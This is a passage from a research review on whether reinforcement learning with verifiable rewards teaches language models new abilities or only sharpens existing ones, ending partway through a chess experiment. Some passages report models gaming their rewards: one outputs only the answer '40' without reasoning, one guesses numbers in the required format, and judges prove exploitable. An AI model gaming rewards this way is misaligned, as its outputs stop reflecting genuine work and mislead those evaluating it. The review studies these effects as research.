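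To test this, they wrote problems in four algebraic systems, including one modelled on a simplified Enigma machine and another on a Rubik's Cube. The unusual notation was meant to keep models from relying on memorised answers. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned, using GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only. The test problems combined two to five operations.

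Before RL, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that subset. A model's accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Since no multi-step problem had ever earned a reward, the zero-signal argument cannot fully explain what these models could learn.

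Whether this is discovery depends on k, the number of attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as a sign that the model lacks the ability. But at their 0.24% success rate, a model would fail 128 times in a row 73% of the time and would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. Rewards also started near zero even on single operations, so some of the gain may come from learning the rules or the answer format. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

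The product rule also assumes that a model able to perform each step can also combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found an exception. One operation moved every digit of a five-digit string one place to the left, with the first digit going to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. After supervised training on each operation separately, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters performed each almost perfectly. The product rule therefore predicts near-perfect results on sequences of two to four operations, but none of the models solved any of 150 such problems in 64 attempts.

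RL on the sequences then did not improve the two Qwen models. The Gemma model reached 48% accuracy, apparently because it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. Supervised training on examples of complete sequences let the Qwen models solve some problems before RL too. After training on 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B had 6% accuracy, which RL raised to 45%.

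Choosing and ordering steps is therefore a separate skill, and a forecast based only on how well models perform isolated steps could be much too optimistic. But the models in this experiment were tiny. A larger model pretrained on many kinds of multi-step work might already have enough of the skill for RL to improve it.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse the same difficulty mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Their one-layer transformer can already perform each operation and only has to learn which one to apply next. They prove that right-or-wrong rewards can teach it short sequences, but that beyond a critical length the initial learning signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

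Training on a mixture of lengths avoids this problem. If each length in the training set is, say, twice the previous one, a model that makes progress on one length can learn the next fairly soon. If the gaps are large, the model goes through long plateaus and then improves suddenly. Broader data could therefore matter independently of model size, because it is more likely to include the intermediate problems. Developers can also build this progression deliberately with a curriculum.

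Learning to solve easier problems doesn't always lead to solving harder ones, though. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves that RL learns a combination of steps efficiently when getting an intermediate step right gives a clear advantage. Without that advantage, RL may settle on a worse way of combining them. In some cases, the quality of the base model determines which happens.

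### Is the jump real emergence?

Researchers have argued about sudden gains of this kind since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published examples of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. In a typical example, models scored no better than chance on a task until they reached a certain size, then did much better. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, repeats this definition.

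In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains their argument that a model's probability of answering correctly can rise smoothly with size while an all-or-nothing score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves.

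Later work has not fully settled whether abilities emerge at a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once pretraining loss falls to a certain level, and that the threshold remains under continuous measures. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. By that definition, a small model with enough good training could pass the same threshold as a large one.

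*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another case from Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. How well models learned the biographical facts changed abruptly with model size and with the proportion of biographies, and the changes also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. The survey also covers an objection from Krakauer and colleagues that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence without evidence that the network's internal workings changed. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

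By Schaeffer and colleagues' standard, the jump in the ten-step example comes from the choice of measure. Success per step rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, so grading each step would show steady improvement.

But in RL, the all-or-nothing score is used in training as well as testing. Suppose two base models get 50% and 70% of steps right. If the stronger one gets enough rewards to reach 95% while the weaker one barely improves, the gap more than doubles even on the smooth measure of per-step accuracy. A threshold in the reward can therefore produce a real difference between models whose base versions differed only by degree, and replotting the results would not remove it.

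Still, this threshold would apply only to a particular problem and training budget. The weaker model might also learn if it had far more attempts. The threshold also depends on the length of the problem. With 16 attempts, a model that gets each step right half the time has an even chance of solving a problem of four or five steps at least once. At 70% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on problems of about nine steps, at 90% on problems of about 30, and at 99% on problems of more than 300. On a training set with problems of many lengths, the total benefit from RL could grow quite smoothly with model size, even though individual problems become learnable abruptly.

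### Learning to try again

All of these calculations assume that a mistake is final. But reasoning models often detect mistakes and start over. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, think this is how a right-or-wrong reward can lead to discovery.

They accept that right-or-wrong rewards mostly sharpen what the model can already do when training uses a narrow set of problems and short answers, for example under about 8,000 tokens. The model can then earn more reward most easily by repeating whatever has already worked, a "rich-gets-richer" effect. In their earlier work on a set of competition problems, models trained with these rewards rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. Training that also rewarded progress during the answer led to many of those problems being solved.

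With more room to write, a model can combine skills it already has, such as finding answers and checking them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 10% of attempts and always recognises it. A response with one attempt earns the reward 10% of the time, while a response that keeps going for up to 20 attempts earns it 88% of the time. RL will favour the longer responses, even if the original model almost never kept going for that long. Setlur and Kumar use this to explain why responses grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1 and in their own experiments. They expect that models that learn this habit will solve still harder problems when allowed to write for longer than in training.

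Error correction would also weaken the multiplicative barrier. If a model gets 70% of steps right, catches half of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once, its success rate per step rises to about 80%, and its success rate on a ten-step problem rises from 2.8% to 11%. The chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts rises from 37% to 86%.

If a trained model solves a problem by making 20 attempts inside one response, that may not be discovery, because those attempts are a lot like 20 separate samples from the base model. Comparing the two models at the same k (the number of responses sampled per problem) then gives the trained model many more tries, so a fair test should also compare them at equal numbers of tokens. The long response has an advantage over separate samples only if later attempts build on earlier ones, for example by reusing a partial result or avoiding a method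 that failed.

This account is about skills, but model size could matter by affecting those skills. A base model that can't tell good work from bad gains little from trying again. If the ability to check answers improves with scale before the ability to find them, RL would have more to build on in larger models, but if both improve together, that advantage might not grow.

### What experiments have to settle

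The theory does not specify how quickly individual steps become more reliable with larger models or better data, or how well practice on easy problems carries over to hard ones outside toy tasks. Even the minimum that RL needs from a base model is unknown. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage is necessary for picking the best of N samples, but leaves the equivalent condition for RL open.

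A strong base model can solve every problem on a fixed test, which leaves no room to measure what RL adds. An experiment on scale should therefore give each model problems just beyond its own ability. If RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, base models of every size should match their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts per problem. If better pretraining lets RL discover new solutions, larger RL-trained models should more often outperform their base models no matter how many attempts the base models get.

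## Small-model experiments with longer training or different data

The models that gained no coverage in the early studies were small, but their training was also short and used few kinds of problems. Other researchers have kept the models small and trained them for longer or on different data. If a small model then learns to solve problems it could not solve before, small size cannot be the whole reason for the earlier failures.

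Such a result can overstate the effect of RL, because the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts, or the new ability may have come from a teacher's worked solutions.

### Longer training

The best-known test of long training is NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from the graph-colouring test. NVIDIA also trained it on varied tasks, and it improved on some and levelled off on others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL's coverage grew on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the starting model did badly.

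ProRL increased both the length of training and the variety of tasks, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The starting model had already been distilled, so distillation doesn't explain the gain over that model, though it meant RL began with a model that already reasoned at length. The gain also didn't extend to standard tests, where the retest by Wu and colleagues found that the model stopped solving far more problems than it started solving.

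Long training on a narrow set of problems can keep improving performance on those problems after accuracy on others has levelled off. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH for 140 steps, or about 20 passes through the data and 1.1 million rollouts. Accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at around 72% after five passes, while success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. On two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the last 15 passes raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

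Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems. On three tests with 976 problems in total, the base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of those but could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. The total therefore fell, and a study that reported only the total would have missed the gains.

Some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem stays the same, and c correct answers turn up across two sets of 256 attempts. The chance that all of them fall in the second set is

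C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. The next table therefore sorts the changes by the number of correct answers in the set where the model solved the problem.

| Correct answers out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses in each row, so the losses are real. The gains are much less certain. The base model solved 61 of the lost problems only once in 256 attempts, which means it could barely solve many problems. With another 256 attempts, it would probably have solved some of the 265 as well.

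The gains did not accumulate with more training. After two passes the model could solve 70 of the 265 problems, nearly twice as many as it could at the end of training.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to updates on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its success rate is probably near 12.5%, and at that rate it would almost never fail 256 times in a row. Further updates on that problem can make the model more accurate but can't raise pass@256. They also make the model more likely to repeat the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

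One experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group of all wrong answers gives no information about correctness. This experiment instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract an average. The updates made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers, including correct ones the model had not yet produced.

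However, the model could already solve many of those problems some of the time. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Updating on such problems may mostly preserve rare solutions that the model already had.

The final version of the method supports the same conclusion. It gives the most weight to problems that the model solves in none of its rollouts and ignores those solved in at least half. The table compares this method with REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm that treats all problems alike.

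| Test | Base model, pass@256 (%) | REINFORCE (%) | Weighted method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The weighted method avoided the losses, but its only sizeable gain over the base model was on AIME 2025, where it solved three more problems out of 30. So the fall in coverage under ordinary RLVR seems to result largely from the training recipe. It is still unclear whether a better recipe can take a 7-billion-parameter model well beyond its base on ordinary mathematics.

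### A puzzle the model had never solved

Sun and colleagues have much stronger evidence of discovery from DELTA, their set of programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues wrote new puzzles and invented a text language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family, called HAS, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

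The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After 12,800 failures, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about one in 4,300.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as the zero-signal calculation would predict. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. At first, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
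2. They then switched to a right-or-wrong reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it shot up, and the trained model ended up solving every test puzzle.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking". The word usually describes a network that memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In their experiments, success on the training problems themselves rose late.

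The second stage could work because each step sampled 768 programs. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, a fully correct program would turn up about once every 13 steps. The puzzles in a family are also similar, so a method that works on one probably helps with the others. Competition mathematics problems are much less alike, so a lucky success on one may not help with the next.

No teacher supplied solutions, so the model discovered them itself, as far as 128 attempts can show. It did get extra information from the test cases, which showed how close each program was to correct. Since this changed the reward and not the model's size, the 4-billion-parameter model was evidently large enough for these puzzles, and the obstacle was a right-or-wrong reward.

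Easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only some kinds worked. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model reached near-complete success on HAS after training on the family that involved matching patterns on the tape, but its success rate stayed low after training on the other, which involved treating the colours as digits of a number and comparing sizes. A broad training set might therefore help because it is more likely to include useful intermediate tasks, but extra variety without such tasks would do little.

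On a harder family called PREPEND, however, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program during training. A larger model might have succeeded, but the experiment doesn't test that.

When a model trains on hard mathematics problems, it can earn rewards for guessing the answer without reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained repeatedly on a single hard geometry problem, earned rewards for writing only the answer, 40. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Manufactoria puzzles mostly avoid this risk because a program has to handle many different tapes, so a lucky guess rarely earns full credit.

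Training on many hard problems at once didn't work well either. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its average accuracy on five tests fell slightly, from 36.1% to 35.5%. When it trained on problems it had solved in some but not all of eight attempts, its accuracy reached 47.6%.

### Combining skills

Combining skills the model already has would be a less demanding kind of discovery. Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), found that RL can teach a model to calculate f(g(x)) if it can already calculate f(x) and g(x).

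*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with theirs. The problems involved evaluating and inverting functions over a finite field, a number system with a finite set of elements. One model first had supervised training on single problems and on chains of two, where the first answer feeds into the second problem. Another had supervised training on single problems only. Both then had RL on chains of three to five problems. RL improved the model that had seen chains of two but not the other model, even though the other had learned the individual skills.

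This fits Qu's earlier finding that tiny models could perform each operation on a string of digits but not apply several in a row. The most likely reason for the conflict with Yuan and colleagues is that models differ in how much practice they have had at combining operations before RL.

Sun and colleagues found that a model could solve problems combining several features without training on any combined problems. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside a container. It trained for 300 steps on six families of 1,000 problems each, including moving containers, gravity and multiple balls. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these features, compared with almost none before RL.

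They suggest that such programs are easier to combine than mathematical ideas because the model can merge pieces of code without inventing a new kind of step. The model had presumably also seen a lot of code that does this. These results are averages over four runs, so they can't rule out that the starting model would have solved some of the combined problems in a few hundred attempts.

The same model did much worse on problems less like those it had trained on. It solved 70–85% of problems at the difficulty it had trained on, 15–50% of medium ones and under 10% of hard ones. It solved almost none where the ball had to follow an unusual path, such as a perfectly repeating bounce. RL had given it a more widely useful skill but had not taught it to work out new kinds of solution.

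### A few solutions from a teacher

The largest reported expansion on ordinary mathematics is from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026). They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds on about 1,950 competition problems.

Each round began with sampling 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability. After supervised training on these solutions, the model trained with GRPO on problems chosen to suit its current ability.

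The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, with 560 problems in total. A problem counts as unsolved if the model did not solve it in 256 attempts.

| Starting model | Unsolved before | Of these, solved after | Newly unsolved | Teacher solutions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 | 103 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 | 60 |
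| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 | 70 |

In total, 226 of 538 unsolved problems became solvable, while 38 others stopped being solvable. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

The teacher may well have supplied the new ability. Cai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RLVR, but not with a model that had only the supervised training on the teacher's solutions. Even a hundred solutions could be enough, because the teacher was told to check its work halfway through, try a second approach and confirm that the reasoning was consistent. A model could pick up those habits from a few examples and apply them to many other problems.

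Some of the scores before training also look oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had distilled from a much stronger reasoning model, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 40.0%. The test setup may have cut off long answers or failed to read them. If so, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to fit the setup. Ordinary RLVR without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the full method did, which also suggests that the starting score was artificially low.

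The reported results are also inconsistent. The benchmark scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed about 53 problems before training, not 86, so the total of 226 may be too high. The accuracy of the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 appears as 63.9% in one place and 46.1% in another. The experiment is decent evidence that a small amount of outside help can make RL more productive on hard problems, but it doesn't show that RL discovered the solutions.

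### New features inside the model

All of these studies evaluate a model by its answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also looks for new reasoning in the model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

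In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO on MATH for 58 steps. Each of the model's features was scored on how much more strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other words. Thirteen features scored close to zero at the earliest checkpoints and clearly above zero by the end of training. The study concludes that RL created new reasoning behaviours and did not just amplify existing ones.

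Its four main examples are features that respond to particular wording. One responds to the phrase that introduces the final boxed answer, one to openings such as "Identify the condition", one to "we can write" before an equation, and one to verbs such as "test" and "using". A model could show the same change by writing these phrases more often, without learning to solve anything new. At least the first feature looks like a matter of presentation, since Chen and colleagues found in the overtraining study that base models scored higher on every test when any correct boxed answer counted, wherever it appeared.

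The method may also make the features seem newer than they are. The sparse autoencoder learned its features from the final RL model, so it was better suited to describing that model than the earlier ones. A pattern that the base model represented differently could look absent at first and then appear to emerge.

The same study also gives a good reason not to treat new features as new abilities. When the model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, 35 features emerged that did not emerge with easier problems. Training on problems of medium difficulty produced four such features. But average accuracy on five tests rose from 30.9% for the base model to 31.9% after the hard problems and 38.1% after the medium ones. Many of the features that grew stronger with hard problems responded to surface details such as filler words and mathematical formatting.

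The 13 features are evidence that the model changed internally during RL, but these measurements provide little evidence about coverage. To connect a feature to discovery, researchers would need to show that the trained model stops solving its newly solved problems when they switch that feature off.

### Broader data or unfamiliar tasks

ProRL's gains on puzzles may have come from training on many kinds of task, which might itself expand what a model can do. Or the puzzles may have been unfamiliar to the starting model, so that it rarely solved them and RL had a lot of room to help.

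Some of the best evidence on this question comes from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 200 steps and produced about 1.6 million rollouts. They then tested the models on mathematics, coding and other tasks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

The most common result was higher accuracy and lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task from the puzzle collection Reasoning Gym that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its accuracy fell.

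Both models had trained only on mathematics, so broad data can't have caused these gains. BoxNet and ProRL's puzzles both had low starting success rates. Cheng and colleagues likewise conclude that large gains in coverage generally appear where the starting model's coverage is low.

They also tested broader data on a small scale by adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training set. This improved its results on coding tasks but did not help everywhere. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, training on mathematics alone and training on the mixture moved pass@1024 in opposite directions. So the mix of data affects coverage, but more variety doesn't reliably increase it.

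In their explanation, a model answers by first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL on mathematics makes some strategies more likely and others less likely, and these preferences carry over to other tasks. Performance on one of these tasks rises or falls depending on whether RL made the strategy it needs more or less likely.

RL can widen measured coverage even if the model learns no new strategy. Suppose a puzzle can only be solved with a strategy that the base model chooses once in 10,000 attempts, and that the strategy always works. The base model then has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle within 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the strategy 20 times more likely, the chance rises to 87%. This would usually count as discovery under the coverage test, although RL has only made an existing strategy more common.

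Cheng and colleagues checked whether strategies had shifted by using a language model to classify 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

Sixteen answers is a small sample, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all sixteen 44% of the time. On one question, 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used binary search (finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it), while none of the base model's did. But the base model had used binary search on a different question, so RL had apparently made it more likely to use a known method on a new problem. That can be useful in practice, and people solve many problems the same way.

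Broad RL data is also hard to produce, because many tasks have no single right answer for a program to check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that developers can use learned judges for open-ended writing or complicated work by agents, but that a model may learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Synthetic puzzles avoid this problem because a program can check them, which is partly why so much of the evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from puzzles.

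Interactive tasks are another way to broaden the data, and Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might go further with them than with single answers.

BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) is a recent example, although it is not a small model. BenchFlow used RL to train GLM-5.3-Flash, a released model with 320 billion parameters, on research tasks that physicists wrote. In these tasks the model works in a computer terminal over many turns. The trained model scored 10.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks from several sciences, compared with 4.8% for the starting model. Of six tasks that the trained model solved and the starting model did not, five were outside physics.

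If the gain is real, training in one field improved work in others, so again the training didn't need to cover many subjects. The model may have become better at long tasks in a terminal, which would help in any science. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because the trained model had up to 24 hours per task and the starting model had 8, and different software connected each model to the terminal. The scores also measure success in a single attempt, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same tasks with more tries.

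## Experiments that vary model size and pretraining

The Manufactoria experiment can't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the same training. To find out, researchers have to apply one training method to models of several sizes, or to one model at several stages of pretraining. One developer has compared models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, but most controlled comparisons stop at 32 billion.

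### One training method at several sizes

RLVR failed in a small model and worked in larger ones when Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models on questions about cause and effect. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, some of which influence others, and gives all the relevant probabilities. The model has to calculate one more. There are three types of question:

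- Association questions ask how likely one variable is, given the observed value of another.
- Intervention questions ask how likely it becomes if someone sets another variable to a chosen value.
- Counterfactual questions ask how likely it would have been under a different setting, given what actually happened.

An answer has to be within about 0.01 of the true probability to count as correct.

Lu and colleagues used RLVR to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 problems of one type (association, intervention or counterfactual), using GRPO with 32 rollouts per question. For comparison, they gave the same models supervised training on the correct final answers, with no written reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, supervised training did better on all three types. At 7 and 32 billion, RLVR did better on association and intervention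 questions but worse on counterfactual ones. RLVR also did better at those two sizes when the test questions were of a different type from the training questions.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the smallest one failed. To answer, a model has to sum probabilities over the unobserved variables. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to do this step by step but rarely succeeded. After RLVR, it often wrote down a number without calculating anything. The reward may have encouraged this, because 20% of it depended only on the format, so a model whose calculations almost always fail gets about as much reward by guessing in the right format.

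The larger models got better at the calculation. RLVR shifted them towards removing one or two variables at a time, which avoids long, error-prone formulas. They also made fewer conceptual mistakes, such as treating an intervention as an observation. These findings rely on another language model, o4-mini, to classify the reasoning. Its judgements about errors matched a human check in 25 of 30 cases.

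On counterfactual questions, Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt the standard method, which builds a second copy of the network of variables for the imagined world. Neither a tenfold increase in size nor RLVR led models to use it, and explaining it in the prompt hardly changed accuracy. RLVR improved a method that the larger models already used with some success, which is closer to sharpening than to discovery. However, Lu and colleagues measured only single-answer accuracy, not coverage.

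The comparison with supervised training is also uneven, because only the RLVR models could reason in writing. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better with written reasoning and without further training than after supervised training to answer directly. Much of RLVR's advantage at that size therefore came from reasoning the model could already do.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar split between sizes without any RL. Fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on just 29 answers written by DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out text of the same kind. The large model also improved substantially when training adjusted only a small add-on with 0.03% as many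 trainable parameters, so its advantage wasn't simply that it had more parameters to adjust.

A model can't learn much mathematics from twenty-nine answers, so the large model must already have had most of the ability. If that is typical, a big improvement after RL in a large model is weaker evidence of discovery than the same improvement in a small one, because the large model started with more ability that RL could bring out.

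### Does RL add less in larger models?

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LUMOS* that RLVR builds genuine reasoning ability in smaller models but mostly makes larger ones more efficient at producing answers they could already find. They compared two released versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, one after supervised training and one after RLVR. The table gives results on GSM8K test problems that the models had not seen in training.

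| OLMo 2 model | Supervised, pass@1 (%) | RLVR, pass@1 (%) | Supervised, pass@8 (%) | RLVR, pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17.8 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 94.3 |
| 13 billion | 64.9 | 81.0 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| 32 billion | 75.6 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

The advantage of RLVR shrinks with model size, but most of the shrinkage comes from the first row, where the supervised score looks too low. That score is 47 points below the score of a model less than twice as large. The 7-billion-parameter model also solved 69% of the problems within eight attempts, compared with the 79% expected if it had a 17.8% chance on every problem. Apparently it could solve most of these problems some of the time, which would fit a model that often failed to finish or format its answers.

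The RLVR version's lead fell from 16 points at 13 billion parameters to 12 at 32 billion, but the larger model also had less room to improve. The RLVR version made 46% fewer errors at 13 billion parameters and 49% fewer at 32 billion. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, its lead was about the same at both sizes (17.0 and 16.2 points). Pass@8 doesn't show whether the benefit shrinks with size, because both versions of the two larger models scored above 95% on the GSM8K test. OLMo 2's developers also gave the models preference training between the two versions, so RLVR may not account for the whole difference.

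The study is more useful for judging the role of memorisation. Because OLMo 2's training data are public, Ye and colleagues could also test the models on GSM8K problems they had seen in training. RLVR's lead on those problems was 15.0 points at 13 billion parameters and 10.2 at 32 billion, slightly smaller than on unseen problems. Memorised answers therefore don't explain the improvement, though they may have for some Qwen models.

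### Does coverage shrink more in larger models?

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured coverage directly and reported that larger models tend to lose more of it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They also tested their own method, SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and penalises the model for no longer giving answers that the base model gave. The table shows how much each method changed coverage relative to the base model.

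| Test and number of attempts | GRPO, 1.5 billion (points) | GRPO, 7 billion (points) | SELF, 1.5 billion (points) | SELF, 7 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1,024 | −8.1 | +2.9 | +5.1 | +7.8 |
| AIME 2025, 1,024 | −3.8 | −9.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| MATH-500, 256 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Minerva, 256 | −5.6 | −6.3 | −1.9 | +4.8 |

With GRPO, the larger model lost more coverage than the smaller one on three of the four tests but gained some on AIME 2024. Its average loss was slightly smaller, 3.9 points compared with 4.5. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the evidence that larger models lose more is weak.

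With SELF, the larger model gained more than the smaller one on every test, averaging 4.7 points compared with 1.3. The effect of size on coverage may depend on the training recipe. A large model could lose more when training keeps reinforcing problems it can already solve, and gain more when training concentrates on problems it can't. Results from two sizes in one model family can't establish this, but they are a reason not to extrapolate the GRPO losses to much larger models.

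Nguyen and colleagues explain the losses as interference between problems. If the model updates on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · K · A

η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of the answer being reinforced. K measures whether the weight changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely. If K is negative, rewarding a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to another problem less likely. As GRPO training went on, each update had larger effects on problems outside the batch, and correct answers that the base model gave became less likely. Pass@128 tended to fall further between two checkpoints when these answers lost more probability.

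Larger networks might reduce the interference by keeping different problems further apart. They might also share more between problems, so that progress on one helps with others. Measuring K at several sizes would help show which happens.

### Why the studies disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the same test is easier for a larger model. GRPO gets no signal about correctness from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed. The 3-billion-parameter model was close to failing every rollout on the causal questions, while the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was moving towards succeeding on every rollout in grade-school mathematics. Added size makes RL more productive when nearly all rollouts fail, and less necessary when most already succeed.

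A study with one fixed set of problems can therefore find either trend, depending on how hard the problems are. It also can't separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining, since the larger models in a released family may also have trained on more text. Separating them requires control over the whole training process, which is very expensive with ordinary language models.

### A chess study with control over pretraining

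In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published an experiment that had this control, using small language models that play chess. A program can check every move, and even tiny models can learn to play reasonably well. The training had three stages, like that of many reasoning models:

1. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The full collection contained 54 billion tokens, with four tokens for each move. They removed every game that passed through a position used in the later stages.
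2. They then gave the models supervised training on 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model had suggested possible continuations, which a program arranged as a tree and wrote out branch by branch. The answer was the best of these continuations. All of the reasoning consisted of chess moves, with no words.
3. Finally, they ran GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, most of them easy, with eight rollouts per puzzle. A solution earned a reward only if every move was correct.

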